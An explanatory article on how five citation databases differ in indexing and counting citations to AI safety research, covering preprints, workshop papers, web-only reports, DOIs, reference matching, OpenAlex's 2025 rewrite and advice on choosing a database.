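# How citation databases differ in covering AI safety research

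## How AI safety work is published and how a citation gets counted

A citation index is a database that records which documents cite which others, so a reader can start from one paper and find later papers that cite it. The number of these later papers is the original paper's citation count, which researchers, funders and universities often take as a sign of influence. Five citation indexes matter most for research on artificial intelligence. Scopus and Web of Science are curated indexes, whose owners choose which journals and conference proceedings to include. Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are harvested indexes, which software builds from web crawls, repositories and feeds of publication data.

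Citation databases unevenly cover AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this research appears on preprint servers, at workshops or on the websites of companies and nonprofits, and a paper that looks central in one database can be missing from another.

The idea of a citation index for science goes back to Eugene Garfield's *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955). Garfield proposed adapting Shepard's Citations, which American lawyers had used since 1873 and which listed under each court case the later decisions that referred to it. Every journal and every article in it would get a code number. For each reference in an article's bibliography, a coder would fill in a card with the codes of the citing and cited articles. Sorting the cards by cited article would then bring together everything that cited it. As a trial, Garfield checked more than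 500 articles in one endocrinology journal and found 23 that cited a famous 1946 paper by Hans Selye on how the body adapts to stress.

Software now does the coders' work, but the process is much the same. The heading that Garfield's cards were grouped under is now called a source record. It is an entry for a document that the database indexes in its own right, and it has its own citation count. The bibliography entry that a coder copied is now called a cited reference, which a database may or may not match to a source record.

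### The forms in which safety research appears

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without journal or conference review, whether or not they publish it elsewhere later. The main server for computer science preprints is arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg launched in 1991 for a few hundred colleagues. Moderators screen submissions, but nobody referees them. According to arXiv's *Annual Report 2022*, 204 volunteer moderators covered 185,692 new submissions that year.

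Some AI safety papers appear only on arXiv. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is one of the best-known papers in the field and has no conference or journal version. It sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. Other papers are posted on arXiv and later published at a conference. Paul Christiano and colleagues posted "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which showed how to train an agent on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, in June 2017. It appeared later that year in the proceedings of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. Proceedings are the collected papers that a conference has accepted, and in machine learning they have much of the standing that journals have in other sciences. NeurIPS accepted about 4,500 papers in 2024 (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026,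 *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*).

How often a preprint is later published depends on the field. Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013), in *arXiv e-prints and the journal of record*, matched 63.7% of all papers on arXiv up to March 2012 to a journal item in Web of Science. That figure leaves out conference versions and comes from a period when physics and mathematics dominated arXiv, so it can't be used to estimate the share of safety preprints that are later published.

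Many machine learning conferences handle submissions and reviews through OpenReview, a website where each submission has its own page, often with public reviews. Some conferences also keep the pages of rejected papers online, so readers have to check the decision on the page to learn whether the conference accepted the paper.

A workshop is a smaller themed meeting, usually a day long, that runs alongside a conference under its own organisers. Its reviewing is lighter, and many workshops publish no proceedings, so authors can submit the same work to a conference later. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro presented "Ignore Previous Prompt", an early study of attacks that override a language model's instructions, at the ML Safety Workshop of NeurIPS 2022. A paper's bibliographic record may contain little evidence that a workshop accepted it. In arXiv's listing *Authors and titles for October 2025*,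 the NeurIPS workshop for a paper on recommender systems by Florian Grötschla and colleagues appears as free text in the comments line.

Some safety research appears only on the web, as reports, articles and posts on an organisation's site or a forum, with no arXiv or proceedings version. Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), which broke the internal activity of a small language model into features that people could interpret, is an article on the website of the company's interpretability team. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, used a shared online document to release "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), a long report on how to get a model to disclose what it knows. Forum posts are the least formal. "What holds AI safety together?", by social science PhD students, maps who writes with whom across 200 safety papers. It appeared on the forum LessWrong with a request that readers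 check the dataset. One reader replied that "Concrete Problems" alone had about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar.

Journal articles and preprints usually have a DOI, a registered permanent identifier that databases use to match records. Publishers mostly register theirs with the agency Crossref, while arXiv uses another agency, DataCite. New arXiv papers have received DOIs automatically since January 2022, and arXiv then began issuing them for the roughly two million papers already on the server. Revised versions keep the same DOI on arXiv and on the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, but openRxiv's *Understanding DOIs for preprints* (2025) notes that other repositories follow other rules. If a publisher later issues its own DOI for the finished article, the same work has two DOIs.

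Crossref's public interface returns an error for any DOI registered with another agency, as Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*. Looking up safety papers by their arXiv DOIs in Crossref alone will therefore find nothing. Forum posts and company web articles often have no DOI in any registry.

### From a bibliography to a number

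When a new paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a database counts the citation only if it has indexed the new paper. Curated indexes often leave out workshop papers and forum posts, in which case they don't count the citations those works contain.

Next the database has to extract the reference list, a step that has introduced errors. *Accuracy of citation data in Web of Science and Scopus* (van Eck and Waltman, 2019) compared the bibliographies of millions of articles in Elsevier journals with the entries for the same articles in the two databases. The number of references matched for 96.4% of the articles in Scopus but only 77.2% in Web of Science, where 19.3% of the articles had fewer references than the original. In one article, the missing references were exactly those on a single page of the PDF.

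Sometimes a paper's record lacks its whole reference list. OpenAlex and others draw on data from Crossref, which is not one of the five databases. Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, found 116 million citation links in Scopus that had no counterpart in Crossref, 107 million of them because of missing reference lists. Crossref has since filled in many older links. Even so, Crossref (2026), in *Two billion citation links in Crossref help research travel further*, reported that close to half of its records had no reference information, or too little to make links. Rangarajan and Krishnan counted an average of about 55 references per NeurIPS paper in 2024, so a missing list for one of those papers would mean about 55 missing links on average.

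The last step is matching each reference to the article it cites, which puts preprints at a particular disadvantage. About five decades before 2015, the designers of the Science Citation Index, the ancestor of Web of Science, chose to record each reference's first author, abbreviated source title, year, volume and starting page. *Evaluation of the citation matching algorithms of CWTS and iFQ* (Olensky, Schmidt and van Eck, 2015) describes later systems that use much the same fields. The algorithm of CWTS, a research centre at Leiden University, first requires an exact match on all of these fields and the DOI, then loosens the criteria in rounds. Later rounds accept a year that is off by one or a surname that only sounds similar. If a reference still fits several articles, the algorithm assigns it to the one with the most citations so far, which favours papers that are already well cited.

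A preprint has no volume or starting page. A reference to "Concrete Problems" gives an author, a year, a title and sometimes an arXiv number, so a database that does not use the title or the number can match the reference only by author and year.

When a database matches references to articles, it can miss a genuine citation to an article it contains or link an article to a paper that never cited it. Earlier studies gathered by Olensky and colleagues suggest that Web of Science missed between 5% and 12% of citations, though those studies defined errors differently. Van Eck and Waltman found much lower figures, 0.9% for Web of Science (using the CWTS algorithm) and 1.2% for Scopus. But they tested only references that they could already match to an article by first author, year, volume and first page. This excluded references to ordinary preprints, so the low figures cannot be assumed to hold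 for citations to safety papers.

A citation to a preprint can go uncounted when the reference has no DOI. OpenCitations, an open index built partly on Crossref's data, discards all such references, which made up 698 million of the 1.81 billion in Crossref's April 2025 data. Guenci and colleagues wrote a program to recover the missing links by scoring candidate articles on title, year, author and other fields. On a test set of Crossref references, it found 58% of the correct matches without searching by DOI and 69% when it did. It made no false matches, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the test could register an error on only six DOIs.

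Crossref can match a reference to the correct DOI and still leave that DOI out of its public data. An undated Crossref notice, *Underreporting of matched references in Crossref metadata*, describes a bug that did this to about 11% of available references. The bug occurred when the publisher had submitted the reference with a blank label.

Incorrect matches often begin with a corrupted reference. Van Eck and Waltman examined 60 references that had no link in Web of Science and found that 10 had been replaced by entirely different ones. For example, a reference to a 2014 cancer study by a K. Zhang had become a reference to a paper by a K. Zhang in an IEEE journal on pattern analysis. When this happens, the original paper loses a citation and another paper may gain it.

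Put together, the steps give a simple formula:

observed count = real citing documents × share indexed × share of references extracted × share matched correctly + false links

"Real citing documents" means the distinct works that actually cite the paper. Each share applies to the documents left after the previous step. If a database stores two versions of one citing paper as separate records, the duplicate can also inflate the count.

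In a hypothetical case, 1,000 documents cite a safety preprint. A database indexes 60% of those documents, extracts 95% of the relevant references from them and matches 70% of the extracted references correctly. If it adds no false links, it counts 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 399 citations. It misses about 60% of the citations, although no single step loses more than 40%.

An undercount of this size can distort a ranking because it does not affect all papers equally. A second invented paper has only 700 real citing documents, most of them in journals, and its published version has a volume and page numbers. If the database indexes 80% of the citing documents, extracts 95% of the references and matches 95% of those, the second paper's count is 505, and it ranks above the first.

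### The two sides of coverage

"Coverage" can mean that a database has a source record for a given safety paper, or that it indexes the documents that cite the paper. Garfield distinguished the two in 1955, noting that a compiler must select both the periodicals to take citations from and the articles to keep a record for. In one scheme he sketched, only articles from journals published continuously since 1900 would have records, while a much wider set of journals would supply citations. The endocrinology journal he used in his own trial began after 1900, so the index would have included citations from its articles but had no record for Selye's paper, which was cited 23 times in that journal alone.

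Web-only safety research is often in Selye's position. A curated index may hold hundreds of conference papers that cite a company's web article but have no source record for the article to attach those citations to. The share matched in the formula is then zero, so the index shows a count of zero or no count at all. The citations may still be recoverable, because the database may keep the cited references as text. Web of Science, for example, stored references to arXiv papers as a short code for the subject section followed by the paper's number. Larivière and colleagues searched for those strings to count journal citations to preprints that Web of Science did not index.

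A gap in coverage is harder to repair when it affects the citing documents. Suppose a database has a record for a safety paper but leaves out the workshop papers and forum posts where most of the work building on it appears. The record looks complete but shows a low citation count, so a user can't tell from it whether the paper was widely used. Searching the database won't recover the missing citations, because it never held the documents they came from.

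### What the number can show

Even a perfect citation count shows only that later authors listed a work. If many separate groups cite a paper, it has at least reached them, and Garfield thought the influence of Selye's paper was plain from the 23 citations he listed. But he also found that many of the references were general and told the reader little, and that several articles listed Selye's paper without referring to it in the text. A citation may also be a criticism, and one of Garfield's main reasons for wanting an index was to help scientists find criticisms of earlier papers.

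Citation counts also depend on how many references papers make in total. According to Rangarajan and Krishnan, NeurIPS published fewer than 100 papers in 1987 with about 11 references each, or roughly 1,000 references in all. The 2024 conference's papers contained nearly 250,000. They also found that the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers had slightly more readable abstracts than the least-cited tenth. The difference is small and only a correlation, but it suggests that factors other than the importance of a paper's ideas may affect its citation count.

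*What holds AI safety together?* uses co-authorship to study who collaborates with whom. The students who wrote it considered using citations but decided against it because they found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also thought the meaning of a citation was much more ambiguous than that of a shared byline. Co-authorship is better evidence of collaboration, but it can't replace citations for judging which safety work was influential, because a shared byline doesn't show who used the paper afterwards.

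## What each of the five databases admits and counts

A safety paper that exists only on arXiv can have thousands of citations in Google Scholar and no citation count in Scopus. Most of this difference comes from each database's rules about which documents get a source record and which reference lists it counts citations from.

### Scopus

The publisher Elsevier launched Scopus in November 2004. An advisory board helps Elsevier decide which journals, book series and conference proceedings to admit, and institutions pay a subscription to search the database. In *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*, a February 2026 description of the files it licenses to organisations, Elsevier reported a total of more than 100 million journal, book and conference records.

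Elsevier sets out separate rules for preprints in *What are preprints?*, a help page last updated in August 2024. Scopus includes preprints posted since 2017 on four servers: arXiv, bioRxiv, ChemRxiv (chemistry) and SSRN (social sciences). They appear only in the profiles of authors who already have peer-reviewed publications in Scopus. Scopus records no citations to or from them, doesn't link them to their published versions, and leaves them out of every metric.

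"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dates from 2016, so it is too old to appear even in the author profiles. A more recent arXiv-only paper could appear there, but without a citation count, and its references would not add to the citation counts of the papers it cites. A student or independent researcher who has published only preprints gets no preprint listing.

These rules probably still hold. In its February 2026 description, Elsevier lists preprints separately from journal, book and conference records, and says that the licensed files exclude preprints. Elsevier does not restate the rule on citations there, so the explicit statement of that rule dates from August 2024.

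The two pages give totals of more than 600,000 preprints in August 2024 and more than two million in February 2026. Elsevier does not explain the increase. New postings alone can't easily account for 1.4 million extra preprints in eighteen months, since arXiv, the largest preprint server, received fewer than 200,000 submissions in 2022. Elsevier may have loaded older preprints or added servers, or the earlier figure may already have been out of date. Neither total affects citation counts as long as the 2024 policy applies.

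Scopus keeps a record of the preprints that its articles cite. Borrego and Urbano (2025) explain in *OpenAlex* that both Scopus and Web of Science store references to documents they don't index as secondary entries, which an ordinary search does not return. Elsevier leaves secondary entries out of the files it licenses, so researchers can't use those files to find citations to "Concrete Problems".

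### Web of Science

Clarivate sells access to several databases on its Web of Science platform. Universities usually quote citation counts from the Core Collection, a group of curated indexes that includes the successors to Garfield's original index and a separate index of conference proceedings. Clarivate judges each proceedings volume separately, so finding a safety paper from one NeurIPS meeting in the Core Collection doesn't guarantee that other years of the conference are covered.

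In 2023 Clarivate added a database of preprints. Clarivate's *The Preprint Citation Index* announced nearly two million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv, ChemRxiv and the multidisciplinary server Preprints.org, with a dozen more repositories to follow. The index is separate from the Core Collection, and its preprints do not add to "Times Cited", the count on an article's record, or to journal impact factors. Even a search of all databases on the platform excludes preprints unless the user chooses to include them.

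An article's record links to the preprints that cite it, but Clarivate shows no number beside that link. Suppose 40 journal articles and 300 preprints cite a safety paper with a record in the Core Collection. Its Times Cited figure is 40, and a reader has to open the list of preprints to find the other 300. Adding the two figures could count some papers twice, because some of the preprints may since have become journal articles that are already among the 40.

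Links between preprints and published articles could help find such duplicates. But in *New Database*, HKUST Library's April 2023 notice about the Hong Kong university's new subscription to the preprint index, the librarian Jennifer Gu reported that these links were often incomplete.

The preprint index also excludes servers that don't provide DOIs, as Miura and Sakata (2026) note in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*. They name several such servers, including PhilArchive, where philosophers post papers, and report that no reliable bibliographic database indexed the articles on them. Philosophical work on AI risk that appears only on these servers is likely to be missing from Web of Science altogether.

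### Google Scholar

Google launched Google Scholar a few weeks after Scopus appeared. Its software crawls the web for documents that look academic, and agreements with publishers let it read many articles behind paywalls. Nobody approves a list of titles first. An arXiv preprint, a workshop paper, a thesis and a PDF report on a nonprofit's website can all get source records, and the references in each can add to other papers' counts. This helps explain why "Concrete Problems" has a high count in Google Scholar.

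Google publishes very little about how the Google Scholar index works. It does not disclose the number of documents or list the sites it covers, so a user can't tell whether a forum post is missing because it broke an inclusion rule or because the crawler didn't find it. Studies from around 2018 and 2019 estimated the index at well over 300 million records.

Searching Google Scholar is free, but collecting the results is slow, because Google offers no bulk export and no official API through which software can request data. For *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations’ COCI* (2021), Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues used their own program to copy the result pages in 2019 and solved Google's CAPTCHAs by hand. Each query returned at most 1,000 results, so for papers with more citations they searched the citing documents one year at a time.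 They collected at least 98% of the listed citations for 2,429 of their 2,515 papers, but less than 75% for eight extremely highly cited ones.

A prominent safety paper could quickly hit the same limit. If most of its citations come from the last two or three years, more than 1,000 may fall in a single year.

Google Scholar also omits DOIs from its results. Martín-Martín and colleagues obtained DOIs for 62.9% of the citations from an earlier dataset, the web pages of the citing documents and public registries. They could match the rest to other databases only by title and author. The same citing document sometimes appeared twice, and they did not remove duplicates before comparing the databases.

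### Semantic Scholar

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, launched Semantic Scholar in 2015 as a search engine for computer science. It later added biomedicine, then expanded to other disciplines largely by importing Microsoft Academic Graph, a free database that Microsoft built from web crawls. Microsoft announced in 2021 that it would close its academic search service, so earlier descriptions of Semantic Scholar's sources are outdated. Semantic Scholar now draws on arXiv, publishers, other repositories and PDFs from the open web.

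Its software finds the bibliography in a PDF, splits it into separate references, identifies the title, authors and year in each, and looks for the corresponding paper in its index. The method suits preprints because it doesn't need a reference list deposited with Crossref or a volume and page number. Unusual layouts can cause errors, and the software can't read a paywalled paper unless the publisher supplies the text or the references.

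The free API accepts arXiv numbers as well as DOIs. A researcher with a list of arXiv papers can request each one's record, citation count and citing documents without first matching the papers by title. The institute also offers the whole dataset for download.

There is less independent evidence about Semantic Scholar's coverage than about that of the other four databases. Martín-Martín and colleagues left it out of their study because so much of its content then came from Microsoft, whose database they were already testing.

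### OpenAlex

OpenAlex began in early 2022 as an open replacement for Microsoft Academic Graph and took over its final dataset. The nonprofit that runs it, then called OurResearch, is now also called OpenAlex. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, it now draws on Crossref, DataCite, arXiv, PubMed and thousands of university repositories, and on the text of more than 50 million openly available PDFs.

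OpenAlex checks each new record against the works it already has, first by DOI and then by title and author. If it finds a match, it adds the record as another copy of that work. Otherwise, it can create a new work. It then links each work's references to other works in the index. It drops references to documents it doesn't hold, so references to web-only safety reports are especially likely to be lost.

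Borrego and Urbano found no references for 173.5 million works in OpenAlex in November 2025, or 64% of the standard database. Some of these works never had a reference list, since the database includes 1.7 million library guides and 3.8 million items such as covers and tables of contents. But *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) found that references were missing for research articles too, more often for those from lower-impact journals and less prestigious institutions. Reference lists were completely missing for 57% of the articles from the Global South that fell below the median for both journal impact and institutional prestige. A safety paper cited mainly in lower-impact journals would lose more citations than one cited mainly by researchers at leading universities.

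### OpenAlex after the Walden rewrite

On 4 November 2025, OpenAlex switched to new software, codenamed Walden, and added more than 190 million works. The additions, described in OpenAlex's *xpac*, include all of DataCite and thousands of repositories, and form a separate "expansion" corpus. By August 2026, OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* put the core database at more than 320 million works and the two together at more than 510 million.

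The expansion holds mostly datasets and repository records that match nothing in the core. Many have little more than a title and an identifier, which is one reason OpenAlex leaves them out of search results by default. API users have to add the setting "corpus=all" to see them. But Meyer (2025) announced in *Walden snapshot available* that the first downloadable copy of the database after the rewrite included the expansion records, for a total of 463 million works. Two counts reported as "from OpenAlex" may therefore cover very different sets of documents.

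An arXiv-only safety paper could be in either the core or the expansion. According to OpenAlex's *Repositories*, repository records that matched no existing work at the November switch went into the expansion, while later ones go into the core. A default search could therefore leave out an unmatched preprint from 2019 but show a similar one from 2026.

Walden also changed citation counts for older papers. In *Walden*, Haupka (2026) compared data downloaded in September 2025 and February 2026 for publications from 2018 to 2024. Journal articles from IEEE, a large engineering and computing publisher, gained 2.2 million references (15%), and Elsevier's gained 16.5 million. OpenAlex attributes the increase to better detection of references in documents. The number of records with arXiv-like repositories as their main source rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, though Haupka's count included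 the expansion. Records labelled as conference papers fell by 42%, which affects anyone sorting safety papers by venue.

OpenAlex counts can change a lot in a few months. The forum post *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops* compares two sets of OpenAlex data on one institution's 2024 publications. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the number of works rose from 7,951 to 9,492, and their citations rose 24%, from 305,670 to 377,643. Some of the added citations were new citations to recent papers, and others came with the added works. An OpenAlex count is hard to interpret without the date and the corpus it came from.

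### The missing arXiv papers

Three weeks after the switch, Miura (2025) reported on the OpenAlex community forum that, by his calculation, OpenAlex lacked about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, 37% of its quantitative biology papers and 74% of its astrophysics papers. OpenAlex covered more than 98% of most other preprint servers where DOIs were available. The missing arXiv papers dated mostly from 2007 to 2021, a period that includes "Concrete Problems" and much of the early technical work on AI safety.

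A later paper by Miura and Ichiro Sakata reports a very different result. They matched 2,565,368 of 2,633,433 arXiv preprints (97.4%) to OpenAlex by DOI, which leaves 68,065 unmatched across all fields. If these included 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, arXiv could have at most about 284,000 papers in that field. If they included 74% of its astrophysics papers, it could have at most about 92,000 in astrophysics. ArXiv has far more in both, so the two results can't describe the same data counted in the same way.

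The date of the data may explain the conflict. Miura and Sakata used a copy of OpenAlex from 1 May but do not give the year. They put its size at over 240 million works and expected it to cover most publications up to the end of 2024, allowing for a delay of several months. Both details point to May 2025, before the Walden rewrite. In that case, Walden may have later removed arXiv records or moved them into the expansion, after the high match rate was measured. If the copy dates from May 2026, OpenAlex may have fixed the gap by then.

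The two counts may also have used different definitions of a missing paper. OpenAlex tries to keep one work per paper, so it can store an arXiv preprint as a copy of the journal article rather than as a separate work. A search for separate arXiv works would then count the preprint as missing, while a search that also accepted the journal article's DOI would find it. This could help explain why the reported gap was widest in astrophysics, where most preprints later appear in journals. It doesn't explain why the missing papers were concentrated between 2007 and 2021.

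Miura suspected that the gap arose because arXiv began assigning DOIs only in 2022. But arXiv then gave its older papers DOIs too, and he noted that OpenAlex already held more than 1.2 million arXiv records from before 2022. These facts fit a delay in loading the older DOIs better than a permanent lack of them.

In February 2026, OpenAlex's *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* announced corrections to 44 million works that had the wrong repository listed as their source, or none. Before the fix, a search restricted to arXiv could have missed papers that were in the database under another label. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) still listed arXiv problems to be repaired in the coming months, including language detection and missing PDFs, but did not mention missing papers.

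The 24% figure is therefore a reason to check a list of safety papers, but not a basis for adjusting counts. A researcher can easily do this check by looking up each paper by its arXiv DOI, searching by title for any that weren't found, with the expansion switched on, and reporting how many are still missing.

### What OpenAlex costs

OpenAlex introduced charges for heavy use of its API in February 2026 (*New Features and Usage-Based Pricing*). The data remain in the public domain, and anyone can download the whole database for free. OpenAlex updates this download every quarter and charges for more frequent copies.

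OpenAlex's *Authentication & Pricing* lists single-work lookups by DOI as free, filtered lists at $0.10 per 1,000 requests, and text searches at $1 per 1,000. A free account includes $1 of use each day. If a safety paper has 5,000 citing documents, downloading their records takes 50 requests at 100 records each, which costs half a cent. Doing the same for 200 papers with an average of 500 citing documents each costs about ten cents, well within the daily allowance.

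OpenAlex's annual plans start at $5,000 and are for institutions and heavy users, according to its *Pricing Overview*. The free tier would be enough for almost any study of AI safety papers.

### What the large comparisons measured

The best-known comparison of these databases is now mainly of historical interest. Martín-Martín and colleagues started with 2,515 highly cited English-language documents from 2006, taken from Google Scholar's lists for 252 subject categories. In May and June 2019, they collected the citing documents listed in each of six databases and merged them into one list of 3,073,351 citations. They then calculated the share of all citations that each database included, using only the original documents that all six covered.

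Google Scholar found 88% of all citations, and 26% of the total appeared only there. In engineering and computer science, Google Scholar again found 88%, Microsoft Academic (the predecessor of OpenAlex) 63%, Scopus 61% and Web of Science 48%. Google Scholar also found 93% of the Web of Science citations in that area, so its lead did not come from covering a different literature.

These results are informative about each database's coverage of citing documents but show almost nothing about its coverage of the cited documents, because every cited document in the final comparison had a record in all six databases. The comparison therefore excluded any arXiv-only paper that Scopus doesn't index. For a safety paper of this kind, Scopus misses far more than the 39% of citations it missed in engineering and computer science.

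*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert and colleagues, 2024) similarly restricted its larger comparison to 16.8 million recent publications that all three databases held. On average, OpenAlex linked about as many of each publication's references to its own records as the two curated indexes linked to theirs. According to Borrego and Urbano, OpenAlex stored 586 million references for these publications, against 725 million in Web of Science and 727 million in Scopus. The totals can differ while the linked counts are similar because the curated indexes also keep references to documents they don't index.

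This is encouraging for safety papers with a journal version, because OpenAlex covers the mainstream literature about as well as the expensive databases do. But the sample excludes every preprint that never reached a journal or proceedings in Scopus and Web of Science.

In a third study, *Comparing Conventional and Alternative Mechanisms of Discovering and Accessing the Scientific Literature*, Walters (2025) searched for each of 875 documents in 15 databases and other tools. This "known-item" method tests source records directly and can show that a database lacks a paper altogether. Google Scholar, OpenAlex and a university library's search system had the most complete records, and Scopus had fewer of the documents than either Google Scholar or OpenAlex. The documents came from chemistry, materials science, cardiology, public health, economics, education and psychology, but not computer science.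 Walters did not include Semantic Scholar among the tools.

Which sources a database covers seems to matter more than its technology. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a study that restricted OpenAlex to the journals in Scopus and ran the same analysis in both databases. The results correlated at almost 1. When OpenAlex and Scopus differ on a safety paper, the first thing to check is which documents each one admitted.

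Averages across disciplines can hide large gaps in coverage of machine learning because its researchers publish differently. A database that holds 98% of journal articles but only half of preprints would cover about 96% of the important papers in a field where 5% of them are preprints, but only 69% in a field where 60% are. A safety researcher who relied on this database because a study of chemistry and cardiology found it nearly complete would miss almost a third of the important papers.

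Even a figure for computer science may be too broad. Martín-Martín and colleagues grouped computer science with engineering, where journals matter much more than they do in machine learning. Their citing documents also date from 2019 or earlier, before most of today's safety research existed. Nobody can infer the coverage of AI safety from these studies, but researchers could measure it with the known-item method. They would compile a list of safety papers, including preprints and web reports, from sources other than the databases, then search each database for every item.

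### Choosing a database

| Database | What gets a source record | ArXiv preprints | Which documents add to the count | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus | Selected journals, books and proceedings | In some author profiles, from 2017 on, with no citation count | Indexed publications, not preprints | Subscription |
| Web of Science Core Collection | Selected journals, books and proceedings volumes | In a separate index | Indexed publications, not preprints | Subscription |
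| Google Scholar | Documents that look academic to its crawler | Yes | Almost anything it indexes, including preprints and theses | Free to search; no official API or bulk export |
| Semantic Scholar | Papers from publishers, repositories and the web | Yes, with lookup by arXiv number | Indexed papers whose references it can obtain, including preprints | Free API and downloads |
| OpenAlex | Records from registries, repositories and the web | Yes, but with possible gaps and some records hidden by default | Indexed works whose references it can obtain, including preprints | Free download; API free up to $1 of use a day |

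Google Scholar is the best database for checking how widely a handful of well-known safety papers have been cited. It covers the most kinds of citing document, and a researcher can check a few dozen results by hand. It is a poor choice for hundreds of papers, because collecting the citations would be slow and another researcher could not easily repeat the work.

OpenAlex suits a large study that others should be able to check. The researcher can save a dated copy of the database, include the expansion and publish the exact queries. Semantic Scholar is a useful second source for the same list, particularly when most of the papers have arXiv numbers. Both databases imported Microsoft's data and can share its old errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent databases would be.

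Researchers can use Scopus and Web of Science to answer the narrower question of how far safety research has reached the journals and conferences that the databases' editors select, which can matter to a university or a funder. For papers with a published version in the index, the ordinary citation count is a reasonable start. For arXiv-only papers, the researcher has to search the cited references instead, and should record a missing count as missing. Entering it as zero would put "Concrete Problems" at the bottom of a ranking because of an admission rule.

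## Finding workshop papers, nonprofit reports and web-only research

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", which the Alignment Research Center released as a shared online document, has no DOI, arXiv number or proceedings page. Researchers therefore can't look it up by identifier, and an ordinary title search in a curated index will probably find nothing. The alternative is to look for papers that cite it. How well this works depends on how each database handles references it can't match to a source record.

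### What each database does with the reference

All five databases might index a journal article that cites "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" but have no source record for the report itself.

Scopus keeps the reference as what Elsevier calls a secondary document. According to Elsevier's help page *What are Scopus secondary documents?* (2024), users can see these entries by running a search and clicking "View secondary documents" above the results. The entries have no abstracts and don't open, and users can search some of them only by certain fields. Erasmus University Rotterdam's library demonstrates the method with *Good Economics for Hard Times*, a book by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo. An ordinary Scopus search for the book gives no exact result, so the library directs readers to the secondary documents to find citations of it.

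Scopus also creates secondary documents when a reference is too incomplete or inaccurate to match with certainty. Even a safety paper with its own Scopus record can therefore have secondary documents, and its official citation count probably leaves out the citations attached to them.

Web of Science also keeps references to works it doesn't index. Clarivate says users can search all of its more than one billion cited references with a tool called Cited Reference Search. But the platform's automatic citation reports leave out references to unindexed works. Clarivate's *Citation Reports* says that these reports cover only citations to source records, and recommends a Cited Reference Search for everything else. A citation report on a nonprofit's output would therefore omit every report that exists only on its website.

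OpenAlex drops references that it doesn't match to a record. Borrego and Urbano describe an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex kept five. Three of the missing references were to US Department of Education documents, which are much like a nonprofit's reports, and the fourth was to a book. OpenAlex had a record for the book, so that citation was lost through a failed match rather than a gap in coverage. Scopus or Web of Science could have kept all four as text. In OpenAlex, the missing references can't be searched, and the article appears to have only five references. Borrego and Urbano chose this article to illustrate the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often references go missing.

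OpenAlex includes some reports and manuals that were not issued by a journal or book publisher. One is the manual for R, a programming language for statistics, which is the most cited work in OpenAlex among those with no recorded references. The manual does have a reference list, but OpenAlex includes none of those references. A nonprofit report could likewise have a high citation count in OpenAlex without adding to the citation counts of the papers it cites.

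Researchers who want to use open data can sometimes find the lost references in Crossref, but they have to search the reference text themselves.

Google Scholar may mark an entry "[citation]", which its *Search Help* defines as an article that other scholarly articles refer to but that Google has not found online. Users can hide these entries by unticking "include citations", so the box is best left ticked when looking for web-only research.

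Some of these entries are duplicates. Anne-Wil Harzing, who created the citation software Publish or Perish, explains in *Google Scholar: Stray citations* that a misspelled name or title, or an error in Google's processing, can create a second entry for a work. The "[citation]" label can also be correct, as it usually is for books and software. A nonprofit report might have one "[citation]" entry with most of its citations and several others with one or two each.

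*The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) explains that Semantic Scholar matches each reference to a paper with roughly the same title and authors. The resulting citation network links papers only to other papers, so a reference to a report with no record doesn't add to any citation count. In describing the matching step, the paper doesn't say whether the database keeps the text of unmatched references, so researchers may not find it there. They can check by comparing the reference lists of a few citing papers in Semantic Scholar with those in the PDFs.

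Semantic Scholar may include the report itself. The database is built largely around PDFs, so a nonprofit's PDF report is probably more likely to be included than an interactive web article such as "Towards Monosemanticity".

Gaps in Semantic Scholar can carry over into datasets built from it. *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025) tests how well language models write the introductions to machine learning papers. The researchers looked up every cited paper in Semantic Scholar by title and left out any for which neither of two query methods returned usable data. If all the papers that a paper cited were left out, they removed the citing paper too.

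### Why workshop papers are hard to find

Many machine learning workshops are "non-archival", which means presenting a paper there doesn't count as publishing it. If a workshop has no proceedings, Scopus and Web of Science have no volume to index.

The only public copy of a workshop paper may be its OpenReview page. OpenReview doesn't give papers DOIs, so the paper won't reach OpenAlex through Crossref or DataCite. "Ignore Previous Prompt", an ML Safety Workshop paper on attacks against language models, is easy to find because it is also on arXiv. Without the arXiv copy, researchers would have to rely on a web crawler finding the OpenReview page.

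Searching by venue is unreliable. In January 2023, Semantic Scholar had about 205 million papers but only 40 million links between papers and venues, according to Kinney and colleagues, so about four-fifths of its papers had no venue link. *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (Haupka, Culbert and colleagues, 2024) examined publications from 2012 to 2022 and found that less than half of those in Semantic Scholar had a publication type, such as journal or conference. In OpenAlex, 86% had a type, and other databases classed most of the rest as conference papers. All the publications in the study had DOIs, so the figures may be worse for papers that exist only on OpenReview.

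Authors who cite a workshop paper often write "NeurIPS 2022" or "NeurIPS Workshop" without the workshop's name. A search for "ML Safety Workshop" then misses the reference, and a database may file the paper under the main conference.

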